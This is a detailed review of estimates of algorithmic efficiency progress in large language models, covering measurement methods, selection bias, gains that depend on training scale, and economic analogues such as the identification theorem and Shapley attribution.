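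Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added a separate term for each developer. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Between the first and last of three periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the annual rate is about 3.5×. All of the estimated gain came between the first and second periods. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2× and not statistically significant.

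| Source | Data | Equation or rule | Estimate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | – |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Least compute at each index threshold | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2–200× (80%, around his own guess of 20×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct | 179 models on a common scale | Least compute in each capability band | 10× (median) | 2–400× (range of bands) |
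| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | L = (c₁/N^α)e^(−at) + (c₂/D^β)e^(−bt) | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main | Same scale, with k from 12 Llama models | C = k ln T + b | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), single regression | Same scale, with k and the time trend fitted together | C = k ln T + bt | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
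| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | g_A = g_H/ε − g_T | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | Log-odds of score = β log T + period + developer | 3.5× (7.5× over 19 months) | – |

Less formal figures are mostly at the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a figure of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× that Hans Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling price of using open models. Both are close to the 2024 estimate but only weakly confirm it, because Amodei's figure is a guess and prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. Ho's review adds a case study in which the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on one exam implies 2–5× a year.

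None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Anthropic's safety policy contains an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training alone, but no reasoning for it. Ho and a colleague estimate that the first reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

In October, Tadepalli (2026) took the rate of efficiency progress for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* from the existing literature and found that sources still disagreed by an order of magnitude. In his simulations of AI research with fixed compute and human labour, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

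### How fragile the estimates are

Small changes to the threshold can greatly change the estimated rate. In Scher's data, the rate is 16× a year at 40 points, about 30,000× at 45 and 2× at 50. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300×, but moving it up by 0.1, which the frontier gains in about two months, gives 10×.

Each line is based on very few models. Scher's line at 50 points joins two models released five weeks apart. He tested the other lines by recalculating the rate with one record-setting model removed at a time. At 10 points, which had only three such models, the rate ranged from 1.2× to 10 million×. At 40 points it ranged from 8.5× to about 17,000×. Still, the lowest result was above 7× at every threshold he could test except 10 points, so it would take more than one unusual model to bring his estimate down to 3×.

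Ho and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 to warn how the method can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through the two models implies that the compute needed for that performance falls fivefold a month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year. But the gap comes from differences between the companies' existing methods, not from a discovery OpenAI made in that month.

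Errors in the compute estimates also raise the measured rate of progress, because the method keeps only the lowest estimate so far. Suppose forty models come out in a year, all need the same compute, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will be about a third of the true figure after ten models and less than a quarter after forty, so the researcher would report fast progress when there was none. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× a year because of a few models, including two whose compute figures in the database he later judged to be wrong.

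Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 because the leading companies no longer publish their training compute. That model reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and may have used less compute. If it did use less, the line at 45 points should start lower and fall less steeply.

Regressions have the same difficulty. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, and twenty times the figure one reader used for GPT-4.5 in the discussion under Scher's post. With the reader's figure, training compute at the top of their sample would have grown about 250-fold instead of almost 5,000-fold, and GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful. They repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that outside source, and scale remained the main driver of frontier performance.

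### Catching up and moving the frontier

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in January, and a year later a rival matches it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Catch-up progress is 20×, because the rival needed a twentieth of the compute. In the same month, the leader trains a new model with another 10²⁶ FLOP, using its newest methods. Producing that model with last year's methods would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so frontier progress is 4×.

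The rates would be equal if every improvement saved the same fraction of compute for everyone at every scale. In practice, the rival has advantages. It knows the target is reachable, it may have learned some of the leader's methods, and it can train on the output of the leader's model. The leader may also have used more compute than it needed. Frontier progress could instead be faster if some new methods work best in very large training runs.

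Scher says his figure is for catching up. One reader objected that it combined overtaking the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with overtaking models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim that those models drove the result. The reader still thought Scher's figure was too high, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, but agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

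The exam data show a similar contrast. Among major developers, the compute used for the smallest model to score 15% fell 50-fold over the sample period, which Mertens and colleagues attribute about equally to shared progress and the developers' own techniques. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. For the top-ranked models, added compute was enough to account for all of the improvement.

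Anyone who wants to limit access to a dangerous capability needs to know the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60× a year and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. The compute requirement would fall a thousandfold in about six years at 3× and in twenty months at 60×. The 3× figure describes pre-training up to 2023, while the 60× figure describes recent catch-up, so the low end is probably too low for this purpose. Forecasting what a leading company could achieve with a fixed stock of chips requires the frontier rate instead, and 60× is probably too high for that.

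### Selection bias

The regressions assume that a developer's choice of compute is unrelated to the quality of its algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is unlikely because companies test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the full training run.

The 2024 regression treats efficiency as a function of the date, so every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill lets each developer be better or worse than the year's average by an amount ε, which the researcher can't see. To keep the algebra short, he treats data as the only input:

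ln L = constant − β ln D − βgt − βε

Here g is the true rate of algorithmic progress, in log points a year. A regression that omits ε gives a biased estimate of g if ε is correlated with D. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression overestimates β, the benefit of data, and underestimates g. If they use less data, it underestimates β, and it overestimates g unless the negative correlation is extreme.

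An identity that follows from Whitfill's equations shows why. Let d be the annual growth of training sets in log points, and let hats mark the regression's estimates:

β̂ × (ĝ + d) = β × (g + d)

Each side of the equation is the rate at which error fell. The regression matches that rate regardless of how much of the decline it attributes to algorithmic progress rather than input growth, so if β̂ is too high, ĝ must be too low.

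Whitfill then simulated the problem with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set true progress at 45% a year and β at 0.37, drew random values of ε, and ran the regression 1,000 times for each degree of correlation between ε and the logarithm of D. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much developers differ.

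Whitfill chose 0.37 because it came from experiments that held the algorithm fixed, where selection can't occur. Ho and colleagues got 0.040 from published models, about a ninth as much. Progress in data efficiency is b divided by β, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that they overstated progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so it would cut the gain in data efficiency from 2.5× a year to about 10% a year.

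Ho's team had noticed the gap in the exponent and explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, the scaling law behind the higher exponent (Chinchilla) and an older one by Jared Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes, so they are hard to distinguish using this data. The fitted law implies that error falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, which is very close to Kaplan's result. This supports Ho's explanation, because Kaplan's team also ran controlled experiments.

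Selection can't account for the whole gap. Whitfill's simulation results imply that training sets in this data grew by about 0.95 log points a year. With the fitted values, error fell by 0.04 × (0.90 + 0.95), or 0.074 log points a year. If the true exponent were 0.37, larger training sets alone would have reduced error by 0.35 log points a year, so algorithms would have had to get much worse over the decade. A ninefold correction is therefore too large, at least in this simplified model. The objection still stands, and Ho wrote in his review for Epoch AI that it was potentially quite devastating for his own paper.

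Whitfill sees arguments for both signs. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at algorithms, but a company with much better algorithms may already be ahead and have no reason to pay for more scale. For recent models, the evidence weakly favors the second case, in which regressions overstate progress. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less compute. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to use compute less efficiently, though the relationship was not statistically significant. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, fitting the slope and the time trend together gives 20× a year, while taking the slope from Llama families gives 6×. The sign rule predicts this gap if developers with better methods used less compute, but random errors in the compute figures would also produce it.

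### Remedies from the study of firms

Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described this problem for ordinary production functions in 1944. Suppose a farmer knows she has better soil than her neighbour, so she hires more workers. An economist who compares the two farms without knowing about the soil will overestimate how much extra workers raise the harvest. Economists have since developed several remedies, and AI researchers have started to use the simplest.

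That remedy is to compare each firm with itself. Yair Mundlak did this for Israeli farms in 1961. If a farm's soil never changes, it can't explain why the harvest rises in a year when the farmer hires more people. The developer terms in the regression by Mertens and colleagues likewise remove lasting differences between companies. But a company's methods change much faster than soil. Even after these adjustments, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The bias remains if developers decide how much to spend on each model after seeing how promising it is.

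Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes accounted for changing productivity in a 1996 study of American telecommunications equipment makers. They reasoned that a manager who sees productivity rising will invest more. Among plants with the same age and capital, higher investment therefore indicates higher productivity, so an economist can use investment as a proxy for what the manager knows. They also assumed that a plant's capital depends on earlier decisions, so unexpected changes in productivity this year can't affect it.

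The timing assumption suits AI fairly well, because companies order chips long before they know which methods will work. But a company can quickly move chips between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. A researcher would need to know the total stock and how the company divided it, and companies rarely publish either. Investment is also a poor guide to the quality of a company's algorithms, because it depends so much on what outside investors will fund. Finally, Olley and Pakes had data on hundreds of plants, while AI has only about a dozen leading developers.

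Olley and Pakes made a second correction, for plants that closed. A large plant can survive a bad year that would close a small one, so the small plants still in the data tend to be unusually productive. Data on published models have a similar gap. A company may cancel a disappointing model or release it under a less ambitious name, and outsiders never learn how much compute it used. Correcting for this would require a record of training runs that did not lead to a release.

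Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms. If those aren't possible, he recommends using an instrument, which is an outside event that changes a developer's compute without affecting its algorithms. The Llama and Qwen families partially substitute for an experiment because each developer trained models of several sizes with one method. Their slopes are therefore more trustworthy than those from unrelated models, but there are few such families and their slopes differ.

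Good instruments are hard to find. American export controls reduced the supply of chips to Chinese developers, but also gave them a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. A general chip shortage is a poor instrument too, because it slows the search for better algorithms. A better instrument would be a power failure or late delivery that forced a company to shorten a final training run after its researchers had settled on the method.

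## When efficiency gains depend on the scale of training

The regressions on published models assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. That makes algorithmic efficiency a single number for each year. Recent experiments suggest that the most important improvements of the past decade save a far larger fraction of compute in large runs. If so, measured efficiency can rise year after year simply because developers buy more chips.

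### Neutral and biased technical change

Economists call technical change neutral if it makes every input more productive in the same proportion, and biased if it favours one of them. If a textile mill reorganises its shifts and gets 10% more cloth from the same looms and weavers, the change is neutral. If it installs a device that lets one weaver mind two looms, the mill makes twice as much cloth per hour of labour but no more per hour of loom time, so the change is biased. Stewart and Li list the standard cases in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?* Under Hicks neutrality, which Solow's residual assumes, all inputs become more effective at the same rate. Under Harrod neutrality only labour does, and under Solow neutrality only capital does.

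The formula C = A × T similarly implies that, in AI training, doubling A has the same effect as doubling compute, whether T is 10¹⁸ or 10²⁶ FLOP. If a method works better in large runs, its compute-equivalent gain depends on compute, and a single multiplier describes that gain at only one scale.

Suppose researchers invent a method that needs a tenth as much compute as the old one in this year's largest training run, and suppose its advantage grows with the size of the run:

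G(T) = 10 × (T / T₀)^0.3

Here G is the gain over the old method, T is the compute the developer uses with the new method, and T₀ is this year's compute. The developer increases its compute 4.1-fold a year, and its researchers discover nothing else.

| Year | Training compute | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency against the old method | Efficiency against the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
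| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10× | 1× |
| 1 | 4.1 | 63 | 15× | 1× |
| 2 | 16.8 | 392 | 23× | 1× |
| 3 | 68.9 | 2,450 | 36× | 1× |

Measured against the old method, efficiency rises by a factor of 4.1^0.3, or 1.53, every year, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost 40% of the widely quoted 3× a year. A researcher who used the new method as the baseline would report no progress, and both calculations would be correct.

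In growth-accounting terms, the first researcher gave compute growth the wrong weight. With the new method, 1% more compute raises capability by 1.3%, measured in the compute that the old method would have needed. Subtracting compute growth with a weight of 1 leaves 0.3 percentage points in the residual, where it is mistaken for invention. Economists make the same mistake when they assume constant returns to scale in an industry that has increasing returns.

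### Measuring the gain at different scales

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a function of this kind from experiments comparing LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, with Transformers, which replaced them. An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The team trained both types at many sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

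For each type they fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = k × T^(−α)

L is the error in predicting text, 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, and k is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the removable error therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer and 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage doubles with each roughly sixfold increase in its compute.

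At an error of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower error it needed 29 times as much. By contrast, a Transformer with several features of the original 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Later refinements to the Transformer therefore seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every scale the team tested, and together they save little.

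The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues put Kaplan's allocations into the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate how much extra compute the older advice requires. By their formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

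They then extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the compute budget for 2023, and multiplied the gains together:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

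The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The total averages about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.8× implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 regression on published models. The regression's cumulative gain is 22,000×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenization and many small improvements could all contribute.

People training small models have seen much less algorithmic progress than people training large ones. For models at the 10¹⁵ FLOP level, Gundlach and colleagues combined their 7.9× gain with rough estimates from other studies for data, tokenisation and the mixture-of-experts architecture. The total was 76×, about 1/290 of the 22,000× gain at large scale.

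### How far the result extrapolates

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 estimate is nearly five orders of magnitude above that, and Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is almost another five orders of magnitude higher.

Small errors in the exponents become large errors over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. When they changed the exponent without fixing any point inside the measured range, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this test is unreasonably harsh because it also changes the results they observed. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every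 case, so the estimate of their share (88%) is much better supported than the estimate of the total (3,360×).

Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. This is a bigger problem than statistical error, since the curves fit the data very closely. Better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve and shrink the gap, though the two-layer LSTMs the team tried performed worse. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale, but studies of translation and of other recurrent networks found little difference between architectures in how error falls with more data.

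There is still good reason to believe that efficiency gains depend on scale to some extent. The 2024 regression's estimate of the gains from algorithms is in the thousands-fold, but when researchers test the known improvements on small models, the gains multiply to less than a hundredfold. Either the regression is badly wrong, or there are many important improvements that nobody has identified, or the known improvements yield larger gains at scale. The LSTM experiments give direct evidence for the last explanation, though selection bias in the regression could also explain part of the discrepancy.

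### Progress relative to what?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses only some of the model's parameters. Gundlach and colleagues considered a sequence of such models, built the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× relative to "dense" Transformers, in which every token uses all the parameters.

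The 63% figure describes how badly an LSTM would do at next year's scale, so on its own it is no reason to expect another 63% from next year's research. No developer is considering an LSTM. For a company deciding whether to hire researchers or buy chips, the relevant baseline is the best method it already has.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this argument to conclude that Epoch AI's estimate of an eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of its method. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the post estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency by perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The conclusion goes too far if it means that the measured gains are unreal, because without the Transformer a developer would need hundreds or thousands of times more compute to match a large modern model. But it is a mistake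 to treat a widening gap between two old methods as evidence that new methods are being developed steadily.

Scale dependence would normally make progress faster at the frontier than among smaller developers. But estimates from recent models show smaller developers catching up very quickly. The likely reason is that the LSTM experiments leave out better data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation helps small models most, and it improves whenever somebody trains a better large model. The studies also cover different years and outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues measure error on text up to 2023, while the fastest catch-up estimates come from benchmark scores after that date.

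### Experts and filters

The zero growth against dense Transformers depends on the assumption that mixture of experts always gives a 2× advantage. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and calculated how much compute a dense model would need to match each mixture-of-experts model. The advantage grew as a power of compute, and also grew as each token used a smaller fraction of the experts. They predicted that a model using about 3% of its experts per token would have an advantage of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP.

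To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better while using less than a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted 7× efficiency advantage at one scale, but the claim that the advantage keeps growing at larger scales still depends on the fitted curve.

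Other results disagree about the size of the effect and its form. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an experimental estimate of 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense networks when it counts only active parameters. In that theory, adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, so the advantage would not keep growing with scale. If 7× is right and the effect depends on scale, replacing the 2× in the 2023 decomposition with 7× would raise the total to about 12,000× and the scale-dependent share to 97%. That overstates the correction, because the 7× comes from a 2025 design.

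Some methods become less useful in larger runs. Developers usually filter web text before training, keeping only the pages that look informative. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. They trained models of increasing size on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

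The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with enough compute. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever benefiting from the discarded pages, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better without any filter. Large models also learned something from documents with their words shuffled into random order. A shuffled page about Paris still contains "Paris" and "France" close together, and a large enough model can use that.

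Part of this effect comes from running out of text. A strict filter leaves so little that a long training run has to repeat it many times, and each repetition helps less than the last. Mohri and colleagues therefore reran the comparison with larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens, and predicted that the crossover for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would come at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. If training compute kept growing 5× a year, developers would reach that level less than five years after Grok 4's release.

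The best filter becomes looser well before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates how much text a developer should keep at each level of compute. The best share grows as compute to the power 0.14 for one collection and 0.25 for another. At 10²³ FLOP, this means keeping the top 10% of the first collection and the top 30% of the second, whereas small runs do best with about the top 3%. A laboratory that tests filters only in small experiments will choose one that is too strict for its main training run.

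An architecture that loses to the current one at 10¹⁸ FLOP might win at 10²⁴, but a laboratory without enough compute to test it at the larger scale would discard it. Compute growth therefore helps researchers find scale-dependent methods as well as benefit from them.

### Does post-training follow the pattern?

Almost all of this evidence concerns error in predicting text, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought thinks this method probably depends on scale, but that nobody has good enough evidence to be sure.

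The mechanism is plausible because a model can learn to solve a problem only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose the training process makes 64 attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will solve the problem at least once 96% of the time, so there is nearly always something to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will solve it less than 1% of the time, and almost all the compute is wasted. Better pre-training could move a model from the second situation to the first. Reinforcement learning also reportedly stops improving small models at a much lower level of performance than large ones.

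Measuring the effect is harder than comparing LSTMs with Transformers, because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long process and its result depends on everything the developer did earlier. Its main value may be that models get better at problems unlike those they trained on, and Forethought notes that there is no agreed way to measure this. A laboratory could still learn a lot by giving the same post-training to models of several sizes and estimating how much extra pre-training compute would produce each gain. Unless someone publishes such an experiment, applying the 88% to AI progress as a whole would be a guess.

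### The identification theorem

Economists had already shown that historical data alone can't settle this kind of question. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved it in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, first presented in 1965 and published in 1978. Their proof concerns two properties of an economy, the bias of technical change and the elasticity of substitution (σ). The elasticity measures how readily firms replace one input with another. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms increase the ratio of machines to workers by σ%.

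Suppose the amount of capital per worker doubles over some period, and capital's share of income rises from 33% to 41%. A common production function, with constant σ, implies

s_K / s_L = (E_K × K / (E_L × L))^((σ − 1)/σ)

- s_K and s_L are the income shares of capital and labour.
- K and L are their quantities.
- E_K and E_L measure how effective technology makes each of them.

If σ is 2, the doubling of capital explains the whole change in shares, and technical change was neutral. If σ is 0.5, extra capital alone would have reduced capital's share, so labour must have become more effective relative to capital, by a factor of 2.8. Both explanations fit the data perfectly but give opposite forecasts. If capital per worker doubles again and technology stays the same, capital's share rises to 50% if σ is 2 and falls to 26% if σ is 0.5.

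More years of data don't help, because each year adds two measurements (the growth of output and the change in income shares) but also two unknowns (the growth of E_K and of E_L), which always leaves σ undetermined. The theorem extends beyond this example to production functions of any standard form. In a passage Stewart and Li quote, the same history could come from a function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points".

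AI training has a simpler version of the problem. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, measured against an old method, grew 3× a year while training compute grew 4.1× a year. Let γ be the power of compute by which the gain from existing methods rises, which was 0.3 in the earlier example. Then

ln 3 = (growth from new methods) + γ × ln 4.1

Any value of γ in this table reproduces the history exactly:

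| γ | Growth from new methods | Growth from using existing methods at larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× a year | none |
| 0.3 | 2.0× a year | 1.5× a year |
| 0.5 | 1.5× a year | 2.0× a year |
| 0.78 | none | 3.0× a year |

If compute stops growing, the gains in the last column disappear. Even if researchers keep making discoveries at the old pace, progress could be anywhere between 3× a year and zero, and a forecaster couldn't narrow that range using the combined trend. The standard regressions get an answer by assuming that γ is 0.

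León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) showed that assuming the wrong form of technical progress can badly bias estimates of both σ and productivity growth. A more flexible model, which lets the bias of technical progress change smoothly over time, had given encouraging results for the United States and the euro area. Stewart and Li applied it to Canada for 1961–2012, using unusually consistent official data. Several quite different combinations of substitution and bias fitted almost equally well, so the data could not clearly distinguish between them, which is the problem the theorem describes.

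The alternative is to find changes in input prices that are unrelated to the bias of technology, which Oberfield and Raval say are needed to identify σ. In *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change*, Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2018) used data on individual firms and inferred the bias from the part of each change in a firm's input mix that prices could not explain.

AI researchers have the better option of training the same method at several scales within one week, which separates γ from the passage of time, as in the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. Those experiments imply a γ of about 0.39 for that change, but they don't measure γ for the methods companies have introduced since 2023. Companies could estimate that γ by training one series of models with their 2024 method and another with their 2026 method, over as wide a range of compute as their budgets allow.

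### What happens if compute stops growing

The appendix to the recursive self-improvement paper by Cunningham and colleagues compares two formulas that can produce the same historical record:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. While A is smaller than T, the two formulas are identical. Once A exceeds T, further improvements do nothing. Suppose T stays at 100:

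| A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

If T then doubles to 200 while A stays at 400, capability doubles under the first formula and quadruples under the second, because the extra compute also makes some unused algorithmic quality useful. In the second case, researchers who calculate the residual as C / T would record that efficiency doubled that year, even though A did not change.

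The second formula is deliberately extreme, but it shows why scale dependence matters for self-sustaining acceleration. Under it, AI systems could improve A enormously, and capability would hardly increase until somebody built more data centres. Scale dependence also weakens the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that an increase in A raises capability as much as an equal increase in T. Scaling laws measure only the effect of T. If an increase in A has a smaller effect at fixed compute, the feedback loop is weaker than they calculated.

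Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Economists would call this directed technical change. A company that plans to have four times as many chips next year has little reason to look for methods that are best at this year's scale. It also wouldn't look for methods that need a million times more compute, since it couldn't test them. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, research could shift towards getting more out of small training runs.

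There is some evidence that small-scale progress responds to effort. A recent open-source project, nanochat, spends $73 to train a model that matches GPT-2, which cost about 600 times as much to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and engineering improvements for 2.5. Excluding hardware, the cost of reaching this fixed level of performance fell 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. But much of that gain came from techniques and data that companies had developed for larger models, and small projects would have fewer of these to borrow if compute were frozen.

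Forethought argues that scale dependence can count for or against rapid progress at fixed compute. Past progress would have been slower without compute growth, so future progress without it should be slower than the historical trend. But the historical trend also becomes a poor guide, because each new level of compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding, and nobody knows how much those algorithms could achieve. If developers increased training runs to 10³² FLOP before compute growth stopped, AI researchers working at that scale might find improvements that are useless at 10²⁷ FLOP.

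For a freeze at roughly today's compute, the evidence favours an estimate lower than the historical 3× a year, because measurements support the pessimistic argument while the optimistic one depends on algorithms that nobody has seen. The evidence is much less useful for predicting the effect of a freeze after several more years of growth, when known methods would be running at scales far beyond those at which anyone has tested them.

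Scale dependence also changes the case for limiting training compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. If γ is 0.3, new methods account for only a 2.0× yearly reduction. Over three years, the requirement would fall about 8-fold instead of 27-fold, so the cap would last longer and the research restrictions would matter less. Scale dependence weakens the case for *AI 2040*, which proposes letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because the best methods become easier to notice as compute grows. With enough compute, for example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss.

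## Dividing credit when causes interact

Suppose a developer's model scores 5% on a difficult test. It would score 15% with more compute and the old algorithms, and 11% with better algorithms and the old compute. The developer makes both changes, and the new model scores 29%. More compute alone would add 10 percentage points and better algorithms alone would add 6, but together they add 24.

If the developer adds the compute first, compute contributes 10 points and algorithms contribute the remaining 14. If the algorithms come first, they contribute 6 points and compute contributes 18. Both calculations account for all 24 points, and the two observed scores give no reason to prefer either order.

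In AI, researchers usually have to estimate the 15% and the 11%, because nobody trained those models. With other software, they can sometimes measure all four combinations. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 test of SAT solvers, programs for logical puzzles. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware, so in that field better algorithms alone helped about as much as better hardware alone.

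### Averaging over the orders

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns together. Each member receives the average of what he or she adds, taken over every order in which the group could have formed. Here there are two orders, so compute receives (10 + 18) / 2 = 14 points and algorithms receive (14 + 6) / 2 = 10. For k causes the rule is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

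- φᵢ is the credit for cause i.
- S is a set of causes that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of causes in it. The sum runs over all such sets.
- v(S) is the gain when only the causes in S change.

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. Every order divides the total exactly, so the average does too, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out in applying the rule to bank forecasts. Economists also use the rule for growth accounting. For example, *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) divides output growth among capital, labour, energy and the technologies that make each more effective. According to *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), the rule gives the only division that adds up exactly, treats the causes symmetrically and doesn't depend on their order.

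The Shapley average is a way to divide a total fairly, and here it splits the 8-point interaction equally between compute and algorithms. Without the extra compute, the developer would have lost 18 points of the gain. With the extra compute but no new algorithms, it would have gained 10. Compute's Shapley share is the average of these, 14 points, which doesn't predict the result of any experiment on these models.

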